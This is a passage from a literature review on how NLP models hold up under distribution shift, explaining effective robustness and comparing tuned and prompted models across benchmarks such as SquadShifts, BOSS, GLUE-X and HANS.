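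Comparisons between datasets built by different teams are harder to interpret. Miller and colleagues point out that human scores differ by 10 points between SQuAD and NewsQA, which has questions about CNN articles. Part of a model's drop in score between the two may therefore be unrelated to robustness.

In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (2020), Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues tested question answering under distribution shift by splitting one existing dataset, ReCoRD, into subsets. Their main finding was that pretrained models are more robust than earlier architectures. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites this finding but adds that current language models remain vulnerable to many shifts, including very long inputs and multi-turn conversations.

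### How to calculate effective robustness

In SquadShifts, the models with higher SQuAD scores also scored higher on the new test sets, and the relationship was nearly linear. A new model that does well on Reddit posts may therefore just be better at answering questions in general. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, found the same pattern in 204 image classifiers. To account for it, they proposed measuring effective robustness, which is how far out-of-distribution performance exceeds what in-distribution performance predicts.

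The calculation starts with a group of ordinary models, each with an accuracy on the reference data and an accuracy on the shifted data. The researcher converts every accuracy *p* to the logit scale:

logit(p) = ln [ p / (1 − p) ]

This is the logarithm of the odds of a right answer. It stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, and on many datasets it makes the relation between the two accuracies close to linear. The researcher then fits a line with slope *w* and intercept *b*:

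logit(expected shifted accuracy) = w × logit(reference accuracy) + b

Finally, the researcher converts the expected value back to a percentage and subtracts it from the model's actual accuracy:

effective robustness = actual shifted accuracy − expected shifted accuracy

Suppose that one tuned model scores 75% on the reference data and 50% on the shifted data, and that another scores 90% and 75%. The logits of the reference scores are 1.10 and 2.20, and those of the shifted scores are 0 and 1.10. The line through these points has a slope of 1 and an intercept of −1.10. (A real study would use many more models.) A prompted model then scores 80% on the reference data, which has a logit of 1.39. The expected logit is 1.39 − 1.10 = 0.29, or 57%. If the model actually scores 70% on the shifted data, it is 13 points above the trend:

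| Invented model | Reference data | Shifted data | Expected | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned, weaker | 75% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Tuned, stronger | 90% | 75% | 75% | 0 |
| Prompted | 80% | 70% | 57% | +13 |

The prompted model loses much less accuracy than the trend predicts, but the stronger tuned model is still more accurate on the shifted data. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy when a developer modifies a model. On one test with video frames, image models trained to resist adversarial edits had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But among models of one common design, this training lowered accuracy on the shifted frames by an average of 8.5 points.

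### A testbed of 350 question-answering models

In *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) applied this measure to over 350 language models with between 11 million and 175 billion parameters. They used SQuAD as the reference alongside 15 other datasets, including SquadShifts, NewsQA and datasets based on medical articles, school textbooks and film plots. For the baseline trend, they used models tuned on the full SQuAD training set, with a new output layer that marks where the answer begins and ends.

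They compared this trend with several other ways of adapting a model:

| Method | Position relative to the trend |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompt | above |
| In-context learning with one or four SQuAD demonstrations | above |
| Tuning in the format of a prompt, on few examples | above |
| Tuning with a new output layer, on few examples | about the same |
| Tuning only a small share of the parameters | about the same |
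| Training methods meant to improve robustness (RXF and FreeLB) | about the same |

On SQuAD, the dataset used for tuning, the best tuned model beat the best in-context learner by more than 10 points, but their average scores on the other datasets were similar.

The amount of tuning also mattered. When Awadalla and colleagues tuned GPT-style models on examples formatted as prompts, increasing the number of examples from 16 to 1,024 raised the models' SQuAD scores but lowered their effective robustness. The models gradually shifted from behaving like prompted models towards behaving like fully tuned ones, which is better evidence of tuning's effect than a comparison of two unrelated groups. However, the result covers only this family of models, and effective robustness can fall without accuracy falling on the other datasets.

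Among the tuned models, architecture made no noticeable difference to effective robustness. Size was not strongly related to it either, as Hendrycks and colleagues had claimed earlier. Larger models scored higher, but mostly on in-distribution and out-of-distribution data alike.

Some datasets differ from the average pattern. On the new Wikipedia questions from SquadShifts, every kind of model did almost as well as on SQuAD, so prompting had little loss to prevent. On SearchQA, which pairs quiz questions with search results, prompted models other than GPT-J and the 175-billion-parameter OPT were no more robust than tuned ones. On DROP, which often requires arithmetic, tuned models improved quickly once they had passed about 70 points on SQuAD, so a single straight line fits poorly.

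For the in-context runs, Awadalla and colleagues cut each demonstration's passage to 100 tokens and each test passage to 200. This could have removed the answer from some long passages, so the prompted models might have done better with the full text. The prompted models were also often larger than the tuned ones, so direct comparisons of the two methods have to control for size.

### Why SQuAD is a different kind of reference for a prompted model

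SQuAD's test questions are in-distribution for a model tuned on SQuAD, because they come from the same source as the model's adaptation data. A zero-shot model has no adaptation data, so there is no particular reason to expect it to score higher on SQuAD than on other question-answering datasets. A prompt with one or four demonstrations gives the model a little SQuAD data, but far less than tuning does.

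A tuned model can learn conventions specific to SQuAD, such as how long an answer should be. F1 penalises extra words, so a prompted model can lose points on SQuAD for a correct answer that is too long. Learning the convention raises the tuned model's SQuAD score but may do little for its scores on other datasets. On the graph, tuning moves a model to the right, so models never tuned on SQuAD appear above the trend.

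This can be misleading. Suppose the prompted model (80% and 70%) and the stronger tuned model (90% and 75%) in the invented figures are the same model before and after tuning. Tuning has made it more accurate on both datasets, but its effective robustness has fallen from 13 to 0.

In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) showed that the choice of reference test set can change which image models look more robust. They compared models trained on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photos, with models trained on YFCC, a set of photos with captions. With the same models and the same shifted test set, the YFCC models looked more robust when ImageNet was the reference, but the ImageNet models mostly looked more robust when the reference was a test set made from YFCC.

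Their solution uses one reference test set for each kind of training data. If *x* and *y* are a model's accuracies on the two, the trend becomes a plane:

logit(expected shifted accuracy) = w₁ × logit(x) + w₂ × logit(y) + b

The apparent advantage of the YFCC models then fell from an average of 2.6 points to 0.8. For models trained on LAION, another set of captioned images, it fell from 6.0 points to zero.

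Shi and colleagues did not test language models. Their method requires knowing what each model was trained on and having a test set that matches that data. For a model with public pretraining text, a researcher could build the second reference by writing questions about a sample of that text. The method does not work for a model with secret training data. If that data included SQuAD, then SQuAD is partly in-distribution, to an unknown degree.

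The result of Awadalla and colleagues is therefore a sound warning about choosing a tuned model by its SQuAD score. It is weaker evidence that prompted models generally resist distribution shifts, because a similar correction might remove much of their advantage.

### BOSS: five tasks with harder shifts

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) argued in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* that the shifts in earlier studies were often too easy. They built BOSS, a benchmark of 20 datasets for five tasks. Each task has one reference dataset and three others, chosen to be clearly different from one another and to present a challenging shift.

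They compared small tuned models with several prompted ones, including OpenAI's text-davinci-003. In the runs below, text-davinci-003 received demonstrations from the reference dataset. The columns headed "others" give the average for the three remaining datasets, calculated from the published scores:

| Task and reference dataset | Tuned, reference | Tuned, others | Prompted, reference | Prompted, others |
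|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (Amazon reviews) | 90.9 | 57.5 | 84.6 | 73.7 |
| Toxicity (Civil Comments) | 88.6 | 59.6 | 78.2 | 68.3 |
| Inference (MultiNLI) | 89.4 | 45.5 | 71.2 | 53.2 |
| Names of people, places etc. (Few-NERD) | 79.9 | 54.2 | 48.6 | 48.5 |
| Question answering (SQuAD) | 93.1 | 50.8 | 82.3 | 60.6 |

The tuned models score higher than the prompted model on every reference dataset, but the prompted model has the higher average on the other datasets for four of the five tasks. In named entity recognition, the prompted model's score barely drops on the other datasets, but only because it is already low on the reference dataset.

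This resembles the pattern in question answering, but the choice of datasets probably exaggerates it, because several of them are adversarial rather than natural. For example, ANLI, one of the inference datasets, was written to fool particular tuned models, so it favours models unlike them.

Yuan and colleagues also tried demonstrations from the shifted datasets' own training data. In most cases these did no better than demonstrations from the reference dataset, and sometimes did worse, although they should have helped if demonstrations worked like a small tuning set. On SemEval, a sentiment dataset, text-davinci-003 scored 68.9% with Amazon reviews as demonstrations and 65.1% with SemEval's own examples. The exception was question answering. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for instance, rose from 50.4 to 56.6 on NewsQA with NewsQA demonstrations, possibly because they showed the expected style of question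 and answer.

Some of the toxicity scores seem to reflect a change in how common each label is. The second toxicity dataset, AdvCivil, consists of adversarial examples:

| Model and prompt | Civil Comments | AdvCivil |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B, demonstrations | 89.7 | 20.2 |
| T0 3B, zero-shot | 10.6 | 80.9 |

In each column, the two scores add up to about 100, as they would if LLaMA almost always answered "not toxic" and T0 almost always answered "toxic". About nine in ten Civil Comments items would then be harmless, and about four in five AdvCivil items would be toxic. If so, LLaMA's steep drop is the result of a prior probability shift, and its answers depend little on the text. A researcher who saw only the first row might conclude that the adversarial edits caused the drop.

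BOSS also shows that a straight trend line does not always fit. When Yuan and colleagues plotted shifted scores against reference scores for tuned models, some pairs of datasets gave a straight line. For question answering, the shifted score rose slowly up to a point and then much faster. For inference, it fell and then rose, in a V shape. Yuan and colleagues suggest that models in the falling part of the V are getting better at using shortcuts such as word overlap, and that stronger models learn more of the actual task. A model near the bend could lie well above or below a straight line without being unusual.

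Special training methods helped little here too. Of the five tested, only FreeLB, which adds small adversarial changes during training, improved scores on more than half of the datasets.

### GLUE-X: results for people as well as models

In *GLUE-X*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) kept the training data of eight GLUE tasks and added 15 test datasets from elsewhere. They required the new datasets to have the same types of label as the originals and mostly chose popular public ones. In the sentiment task, for example, models train on short film reviews and are tested on longer film reviews and on reviews of businesses and products. The collection also includes HANS, so not all of its shifts are natural.

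They tuned 19 models and prompted two, text-davinci-003 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, with one demonstration per label. They also hired annotators, who saw instructions and a few examples from the original dataset before they labelled 1,000 items from each new one. These are averages over the eight tasks:

| | GLUE | New datasets | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87.1 | 80.1 | 7.0 |
| ELECTRA-large, tuned (best tuned model) | 89.2 | 74.6 | 14.6 |
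| GPT-2, tuned (weakest tuned model) | 79.3 | 61.2 | 18.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, prompted | 78.4 | 66.9 | 11.5 |
| text-davinci-003, prompted | 76.5 | 65.0 | 11.5 |

The best tuned model beat people on the original data but fell behind them on the new data. The prompted models' scores dropped less than the tuned models' but more than people's. Yang, Zhang and colleagues present this as evidence that even large language models have much room for improvement. Both prompted models scored below ELECTRA-large on the new datasets.

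The same scores look better for GPT-3.5 Turbo when judged by effective robustness. It scored slightly lower than the tuned GPT-2 on GLUE but almost six points higher on the new datasets, so it lies above the tuned models' trend, as the prompted models did in question answering. A developer with plenty of labelled data would still do better to tune ELECTRA-large, even for text from another source. Both comparisons are rough, because the prompted models answered only 1,000 items per task and the new datasets may have been in their training data.

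Yang, Zhang and colleagues concluded that a model's type affects its robustness more than its size does, whereas neither made much difference in the question-answering testbed. The disagreement may come partly from how robustness was measured. Yang and Zhang's group calculated each model's drop in score as a percentage of its original score, and this percentage tends to be smaller for more accurate models. The testbed used effective robustness, which removes that advantage.

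The task itself can also change easily between datasets. In the new dataset for judging whether a sentence is acceptable English, the items come from high-school English exams. One unacceptable item is "Is there a post office near here? Yes, there isn't." The mistake is partly a contradiction between a question and its answer, which a model trained to judge the grammar of single sentences is unlikely to have learned to detect. ELECTRA-large fell from 74.3 to 37.9 on this task, by far its largest drop. People scored only 59.0, so the exam items were difficult for them as well.

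### Testbeds for newer models

These three testbeds predate today's general models, but researchers still use them. Kumar and Mishra list BOSS among the benchmarks for large language models in their 2025 survey. However, Yuan and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that nobody could say which of their datasets were out-of-distribution for the prompted models. In their view, researchers could confirm only a shift over time, using data released after the model's training had ended.

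A more recent testbed, *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, avoids part of this difficulty by going back to tuning. It divides real user prompts into 192 pairs of familiar and unfamiliar sets and uses 81 tuned models. For each pair, it tests two models on the unfamiliar prompts, one tuned on the familiar set and one tuned on the unfamiliar set. If the unfamiliar prompts are simply harder, both models should do badly, so the gap between them estimates the effect of the shift better than an ordinary drop in score does. The design measures how well tuning carries over to new prompts, but not how a general model responds to them without tuning.

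Good results on a collection of older datasets can also be misleading if the datasets resemble the model's pretraining data. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that a model may look robust because of this resemblance, and then fail when its goals or the form of the interaction change. A prompted model could do equally well on Wikipedia, news and product reviews because its pretraining data included a great deal of all three. That result is useful to anyone who works with such text, but it is weak evidence of how the model would perform on material that was rare in its pretraining data.

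## Direct comparisons of tuning and prompting

In most testbeds for natural shifts, prompted models lost less accuracy than tuned ones, but the prompted models were usually much larger. Some researchers conclude that prompting is the more robust method. Others think those comparisons were unfair, and that tuning is just as robust when both methods start from the same model.

### GPT-3 against tuned BERT and RoBERTa

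In *Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable*, Si, Gan and colleagues (2022) argued for prompting, using a version of GPT-3 called code-davinci-002. They prompted the model with 8 or 16 demonstrations picked at random from a standard training set and tested it on data from other sources. They compared its results with those of BERT and RoBERTa models tuned on the same training sets and given the same tests.

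Two of the tests have not come up so far. MRQA is a collection of reading tests in which models learn from six datasets and face six others. AdvGLUE contains GLUE items that attack programs altered and people then filtered. The table compares GPT-3 with RoBERTa, the stronger of the two tuned models on HANS:

| Shifted test | RoBERTa, ordinary | RoBERTa, shifted | GPT-3, ordinary | GPT-3, shifted |
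|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRQA, six new datasets | 81.6 | 62.1 | 79.8 | 77.2 |
| AdvGLUE | 91.7 | 51.7 | 84.2 | 69.3 |
| BoolQ contrast set | 86.1 | 71.1 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| HANS (after MultiNLI) | 89.1 | 77.1 | 77.6 | 75.3 |
| PAWS (after Quora pairs) | 89.0 | 39.5 | 83.5 | 73.7 |

GPT-3 lost less accuracy in every row, and in four of the five it was also more accurate on the shifted data. The exception is HANS, where RoBERTa did better on both MultiNLI and HANS, and GPT-3's gap is small mainly because its MultiNLI score was already low. On PAWS, GPT-3 clearly avoided the word-overlap shortcut, but if the test used the Quora pairs, a program that always answered "not a paraphrase" would do almost as well.

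On MRQA, GPT-3 averaged 77.2 on the new datasets whether its eight demonstrations came from the original datasets or the new ones. Si and colleagues suggest that demonstrations mostly specify the task and give little information about what the inputs will look like. In the BOSS benchmark, however, question answering was the one task where demonstrations from the new dataset helped, so the effect of their source may vary between models.

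The model's confidence showed a similar pattern. Expected calibration error is the average gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right. GPT-3's calibration error on TriviaQA was 1.6 points with demonstrations from another quiz dataset, Natural Questions, and 3.8 with demonstrations from TriviaQA itself. Using the Natural Questions demonstrations lowered accuracy by less than a point. A search-based system built on BERT and tuned on Natural Questions had a calibration error of 29.4 on that dataset, 33.1 on TriviaQA and 45.7 on a third dataset, HotpotQA.

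### Swapping the adaptation data

The first experiment in *Mind the instructions* tested more directly whether models pick up shortcuts from their adaptation data. Weber and colleagues used two sizes of tuned RoBERTa. Their prompted models were LLaMA, with 7 to 65 billion parameters, and Alpaca, an instruction-tuned version of LLaMA in the same sizes. Each prompt contained five demonstrations with balanced labels.

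The experiment covered inference, paraphrase detection and question answering. Each task had an ordinary dataset (MultiNLI, Quora Question Pairs or SQuAD) and one or more "adversarial" ones, such as HANS, ANLI and PAWS. The "adversarial" datasets for SQuAD included SquadShifts, although its shifts are natural.

To summarise the results, Weber and colleagues plotted two scores for each model. They had rescaled the scores so that guessing gives zero. If *x* is the score without a shift and *y* the score with one, they fitted a line through the origin:

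y = βx, where β = Σxy / Σx²

A slope β of 1 means the shift made no difference, and a slope near 0 means almost nothing the model learned carried over.

In the first comparison, all models adapted to ordinary data. Here *x* is the score on ordinary test items and *y* is the score on adversarial ones. The slopes for prompted models were significantly closer to 1 than those for tuned models on all three tasks, with Alpaca slightly ahead of LLaMA. The prompted models' slopes were still below 1, which could mean that these models used some shortcuts or that the adversarial items were harder. For example, one of the adversarial SQuAD sets accepts only one reference answer, while SQuAD accepts three.

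The second comparison separates these explanations by keeping the test fixed. Now *y* is the same as before, but *x* is the score on the same adversarial test after adapting to adversarial data. Any difficulty in the items affects both scores. Some invented figures show how this works:

| Invented model | Ordinary data, ordinary test | Ordinary data, adversarial test | Adversarial data, adversarial test | First slope | Second slope |
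|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned | 90 | 45 | 85 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Prompted | 70 | 56 | 58 | 0.80 | 0.97 |

Most of the prompted model's apparent loss in the first comparison came from harder items, since better demonstrations would have raised its score by only two points. The tuned model's loss came from what it learned. The real results were similar. Nearly all the prompted models' slopes moved closer to 1 without quite reaching it, while the tuned models' slopes remained far below 1.

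Weber and colleagues also used an analysis of variance to estimate how much each factor contributed to differences in the prompted models' accuracy. The type of demonstration had no significant effect (p = 0.72) and accounted for less than 0.1% of the variation, compared with about 20% for model size. This analysis pooled all the tasks, so opposite effects on different tasks would have cancelled out.

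A slope of 1 is not always a good sign, because a model that ignores its demonstrations also gets one, however inaccurate it is. The tuned models also had an advantage in the second comparison, because one fifth of their "adversarial" training mix came from the same collection as the test items. Their higher score includes whatever they learned about that collection's sentence types and labelling patterns. A tuned model's low slope therefore partly reflects how much it learns from any data it sees.

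Five demonstrations also contain little evidence of a shortcut. Only about 3% of five-example prompts drawn from MultiNLI would include even one of the full-overlap items that McCoy and colleagues counted in that dataset, so a model could hardly learn the HANS shortcut from its prompt.

### The same models, tuned and prompted

Mosbach and colleagues objected that earlier studies had changed the method and the model at the same time. They tested both tuning and prompting on each of seven OPT models, which shared the same pretraining data and ranged from 125 million to 30 billion parameters. Each method used 16 examples. The researchers repeated this with ten random samples because results vary a lot with the choice of examples.

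For natural language inference, the examples came either from MultiNLI without its neutral items or from RTE, a smaller dataset with two labels. The shifted test set was the word-overlap part of HANS. Tuning also used a prompt format, with "Yes" and "No" as the answers, to make the methods as similar as possible.

Their results compare every size of tuned model with every size of prompted model. The fair comparisons are those in which both have the same size. These are the differences in average HANS accuracy, tuning minus prompting, in percentage points:

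| Parameters | Examples from RTE | Examples from MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | +2 | +1 |
| 2.7 billion | +3 | +1 |
| 6.7 billion | +12 | +9 |
| 13 billion | +11 | +8 |
| 30 billion | −2 | 0 |

Prompting has no general advantage here, but it can seem to have one when the models compared differ in size. With RTE examples, the prompted 30-billion-parameter model beat the tuned 350-million-parameter model by 9 points. That tuned model is about as large as the RoBERTa that Si and colleagues tested on HANS. A researcher who saw only that 9-point gap might conclude that prompting was more robust, but the tuned 6.7-billion-parameter model did slightly better than the prompted 30-billion-parameter one.

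The same-size results also have a weakness. With RTE examples, tuning was ahead in the middle of the size range because the prompted models were still scoring close to 50% on HANS, which a model can get by giving the same answer to every item. The tuned models averaged about 62% at 6.7 billion parameters, 64% at 13 billion and 59% at 30 billion, while the prompted ones averaged about 50%, 53% and 61%. All the prompted models up to 6.7 billion parameters had the same average to within rounding, so they were probably giving one answer to almost every item.

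Mosbach and colleagues expected their findings to hold for larger models, which they could not afford to run. Their results are equally consistent with prompting overtaking tuning in a larger model, because prompting was still improving quickly at 30 billion parameters and tuning was not.

A second family of models, Pythia, gave similar results on RTE, with tuning ahead by 8 points at 6.9 billion parameters and by 6 at 12 billion. The third dataset, Quora Question Pairs, was uninformative because only 10 of the 70 tuned models beat a program that always gives the more common answer. The study therefore provides little evidence about PAWS, where GPT-3's advantage over the small tuned models was largest.

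### Choosing a checkpoint

The differences above come from the checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) that scored best on ordinary data, since developers usually choose checkpoints this way. The results depend heavily on that choice, because OPT's accuracy on HANS sometimes rose or fell sharply during tuning as the model was trained repeatedly on the same small set of examples.

Mosbach and colleagues found that only the largest tuned models did well on HANS when they chose checkpoints by in-domain accuracy, but smaller ones also did well when they chose by HANS accuracy. With checkpoints chosen by HANS accuracy, 7 of the 10 runs that tuned a 2.7-billion-parameter model on RTE examples did at least as well on HANS as on RTE. The paper's conclusion that tuning beats prompting at 30 billion parameters seems to depend on choosing checkpoints this way, since tuning only matches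 prompting or does slightly worse at that size when checkpoints are chosen by in-domain accuracy.

Mosbach and colleagues showed that 50 labelled items are enough to choose by HANS accuracy, which would normally require a large labelled sample of the shifted data. They tuned the 13-billion-parameter model three times, on 128 examples each time, and found a correlation of 0.99 between its accuracy on 50 random HANS items and its accuracy on the full set. A sample this small can't measure accuracy precisely, but it can detect swings this large.

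Fifty labelled items are easy to obtain, but they are about three times as many as the 16 that the models in the main comparison had for tuning. They must also come from the shift the system will face, so the developer has to know in advance what will change. The developer could also use them to choose between prompts. The result still shows that models often pass through a state during tuning that generalises well, and that ordinary test scores do not identify it.

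This instability may be partly a property of OPT. Boglioni and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, saw the swings again in OPT but not in OLMo2. They also tested whether HANS can stand in for other shifted datasets. At each checkpoint, they calculated how far the model's accuracy on each dataset was above or below what its ordinary accuracy predicted, and correlated these differences across datasets. For some pairs of datasets, the correlation was positive with one model and negative with another, so results on HANS alone cannot settle a dispute about robustness in general.

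### Applying the objection to the earlier studies

Mosbach and colleagues applied their criticism directly to Si and colleagues' comparison of GPT-3 with RoBERTa-large. GPT-3 has about 500 times as many parameters, and it received a handful of examples while RoBERTa-large received a full training set. Mosbach and colleagues accept the finding for those models but argue that it does not support conclusions about the two methods in general.

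The same criticism applies to Weber and colleagues' comparison. Their smallest LLaMA has about 20 times as many parameters as their larger RoBERTa, and their largest LLaMA has over 500 times as many as their smaller RoBERTa. Tuning used thousands of examples, while each prompt contained five. ANLI's second round also put RoBERTa at a disadvantage, because its writers wrote examples to fool that model. Weber and colleagues acknowledge all this in their limitations. They say they wanted to show effects that matter in practice, and they refer readers to Mosbach and colleagues for a fair comparison.

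They are still right that someone choosing between a tuned RoBERTa and a prompted LLaMA should expect the RoBERTa to be more affected by artefacts in its training data, but the experiment does not show that tuning is the cause.

Mosbach and colleagues' experiment does not show that ordinary tuning is safe. A random sample of 16 MultiNLI items has only about a 9% chance of including a full-overlap item, so the models had little opportunity to learn the artefacts of a large dataset. With up to 128 examples, HANS accuracy improved in the larger OPT models and stayed low in the smallest ones. This suggests that more data need not be harmful, but MultiNLI is about 3,000 times larger than the largest sample tested.

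The models that Gupta and colleagues tuned on large training sets fill part of this gap. The best of them nearly solved the word-overlap part of HANS but not PAWS, so size seems to remove some shortcuts in tuned models and leave others. The cleanest test would be to tune one copy of a large model on all of MultiNLI or Quora, prompt another with examples from the same data, and compare the two on several challenge sets.

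### Tuning through a prompt

Tuning in a prompt format makes it possible to study the format separately from the change of parameters. Raman, Maini and colleagues (2023), in *Model-tuning Via Prompts Makes NLP Models Adversarially Robust*, tuned the same RoBERTa model in two ways on the same full datasets. One version had a new classifier head, an output layer with untrained weights. The other filled in a blank in a template such as "This movie is ___". They then ran attack programs that replace words or introduce misspellings. These are the accuracies before and after *TextFooler*, one of the word-level attacks:

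| Dataset | Head, ordinary | Template, ordinary | Head, attacked | Template, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 93.6 | 93.9 | 40.2 | 46.9 |
| AG News (news topics) | 94.5 | 94.3 | 42.9 | 51.5 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 80.6 | 82.0 | 28.2 | 42.9 |

The template version was about 8 points more accurate across these datasets under four attacks. Accuracy on unattacked inputs hardly differed, so a standard test would not have revealed this advantage. On natural shifts the gain was much smaller, about 2 points across five sentiment datasets.

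Raman and colleagues tested three explanations for why the template version is more robust than the version with a head. The first was that the head's untrained weights make the model fragile. Adding untrained weights to the template version made it much less robust, and removing a layer of them from the version with the head made it more robust. The second was that filling in blanks resembles pretraining. The results supported this too, since the two versions were about equally robust without pretraining. The third, that label words such as "great" carry useful meaning, failed because arbitrary words such as "jack" and "jill" worked about as well.

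Part of the gain comes from averaging the template version's answer over several templates, which the researchers found makes it harder to fool. Human readers were 11% less accurate on the attacked texts than on the originals, so some of the edits had probably changed the right answer or made it unclear.

Mosbach and colleagues likewise found that the prompt format did better overall than a new head when they tuned OPT on 16 RTE examples. They got similar results with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Changing fewer parameters did not in itself make the model more or less robust.

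A recent result from safety filtering is consistent with this. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compared classifier heads with an 8-billion-parameter model that writes out whether a prompt is harmful. The classifiers scored 1 to 8 points higher on familiar data, though only the largest lead was clearly established. They scored 8 to 23 points lower on WildJailbreak, an unfamiliar set. They also flagged far more of the harmless prompts in a third set, OR-Bench, but the differences on a fourth, ToxicChat, were small. Some of the classifiers were BERT-style encoders, so they differed from the generative model in more than output format.

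A tuned model may fail to follow the prompt in its input. Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, trained models on many classification tasks, each with its own prompt. This improved accuracy on unseen related tasks, but the tuned models sometimes failed to follow a completely different classification prompt on the same kind of text. Mixing in general instruction data reduced the problem. This failure is a risk of tuning, since a prompted model has had no such training on one kind of text, and a test with a fixed task would miss it.

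### Shifts in topic, domain and language

Challenge sets cover only one kind of shift. Waldis and Gurevych (2023), in *Bridging Topic, Domain, and Language Shifts*, built eleven tasks from research on arguments, stance, sentiment and inference. Each task held out a topic, domain or language for testing, such as nuclear energy, social media posts or French text. They also made ordinary splits of the same size to measure how much the shift lowered performance.

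They used three small models, and each served both as a tuned and as a zero-shot model. These are average F1 scores on the shifted data, with the score of an ordinary split in the last column:

| Model | Zero-shot prompt | Tuned, new head | Tuned, prompt format | New head, ordinary split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 45.7 | 66.8 | 66.4 | 78.9 |
| RoBERTa | 52.3 | 69.1 | 71.3 | 80.5 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 50.6 | 72.3 | 74.6 | 82.2 |

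For models this small, tuning was far more accurate than zero-shot prompting even on new topics and domains. The prompt format helped RoBERTa and DeBERTa-v3 but not BERT. DeBERTa-v3's largest gain was in classifying arguments about new topics, where the format raised its score from 64.0 to 74.6, close to the 75.2 on the ordinary split.

Waldis and Gurevych also prompted ChatGPT with demonstrations on the English tasks. On average it did worse than the tuned models, but it did better where label proportions differed strongly between training and test data. The most extreme case was stance detection, where DeBERTa-v3 scored 33.0 at best on the shifted data, compared with 63.3 on the ordinary split. Tuning teaches a model how common each label is in its training set, which hurts its performance when the proportions change.

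This is a prior probability shift, so a developer who knows the new class proportions may easily match prompting's advantage by correcting the tuned model's probabilities. Waldis and Gurevych point out that ChatGPT may also have seen some of the test data in pretraining. Because ChatGPT is much larger than the tuned models, even its partial success cannot be credited to prompting.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

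*Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful recent attempt at a matched comparison. It uses 18 open models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters and the same examples for tuning and prompting. For each model, it reports results at the number of training passes that worked best for tuning and the number of example repetitions that worked best for prompting.

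Most of Ghosh and colleagues' work uses invented languages, but they also compared tuning and prompting on MultiNLI. Tuning did better both on the genres in the examples and on new ones. This agrees with Mosbach and colleagues, although a change of genre is a weak test of generalisation. It hardly affected the original BERT, and Ghosh and colleagues also saw no substantial difference between results on familiar and new genres. Qwen-2.5-7B was far ahead of the other models with both methods, which they take as a sign that it may already have been trained on MultiNLI.

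Ghosh and colleagues also suggest why earlier studies disagree. Several that favoured tuning gave the two methods different models or different numbers of examples. Some that favoured prompting stopped tuning too early, and Ghosh and colleagues include Awadalla and colleagues' question-answering study among these because it made only two to five passes over the data. On artificial data, where researchers control what a model has seen, tuning had no advantage under a shift in Ghosh and colleagues' experiments, and prompting sometimes did better in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025).

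Unequal comparisons are still common, often for practical reasons. *Small LLMs for Medical NLP* (2026) trained models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on Italian medical tasks and tested them on six other datasets. Training improved their results on these datasets, but by less than on familiar data, and they remained behind a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 prompted with four demonstrations. This is useful to a hospital choosing between these systems, but it does not show whether the larger model did better because of its size or because it had not been tuned.

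The latest general models have not removed the advantage of tuning on familiar data. In *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) took 46 English test sets from recent papers and replaced each paper's method with Jev, a model that returns a probability for every option in a question. With a zero-shot prompt, Jev matched or beat the published method on 12 of the 46. With 500 labelled training examples and a validation set, improving the prompts and calibrating the answers closed a median of 72% of the remaining gap, whereas tuning the open model Qwen3.8-27B with LoRA closed 97%.

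Šuppa and Kopčan tested on each paper's own data, so their results don't measure performance under shift, but their explanation for the gap is relevant to it. On 18 of the 34 test sets where Jev did worse, they thought the main cause was a convention that the label's name does not reveal. In one dataset, annotators used "Incitement to Violence" for posts that promote hate groups. A tuned model can learn such a convention from the labels. If the next dataset's annotators followed a different one, the model would make errors by applying what it had learned, and would seem less robust because it had learned its original task well.

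None of these matched comparisons includes a model larger than OPT's 30 billion parameters. Companies do let customers tune some larger models, but Mosbach and colleagues left GPT-3 out because outsiders could not tell how its tuning service worked. The table sets out what the main studies kept the same:

| Study | Same model for both methods? | Same examples? | Result on shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|
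| Si and colleagues | no, GPT-3 against BERT and RoBERTa | no, 8 or 16 against full training sets | prompting lost less accuracy, but RoBERTa scored higher on HANS |
| Weber and colleagues | no, LLaMA and Alpaca against RoBERTa | no, 5 against thousands | the type of adaptation data mattered much less to prompted models |
| Mosbach and colleagues | yes, OPT and Pythia | yes, 16 | tuning ahead at middle sizes, about level at 30 billion parameters |
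| Raman and colleagues | yes, tuned with a template or a new head | yes, full training sets | template about 8 points better under attack and 2 on natural shifts |
| Waldis and Gurevych, small models | yes | no, none against full training sets | tuning in a prompt format ahead of zero-shot prompting by 19 to 24 points |
| Waldis and Gurevych, ChatGPT | no | no | tuning ahead on average, prompting ahead where label proportions changed |
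| Ghosh and colleagues, MultiNLI | yes, up to 13 billion parameters | yes | tuning ahead on both familiar and new genres |
| *Small LLMs for Medical NLP* | no, 1 to 1.7 billion parameters against 32 billion | no, training sets against 4 demonstrations | the larger prompted model ahead |

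## Experiments with invented languages and facts

Most comparisons of tuning and prompting use public datasets, so a general model may have read the test items in pretraining. Some researchers avoid this by making up their data, such as a small artificial language or facts about imaginary animals. They then know which data the model has learned from and how each test item differs from that data. But made-up data looks little like the text people send to a language model.

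### SCAN and COGS

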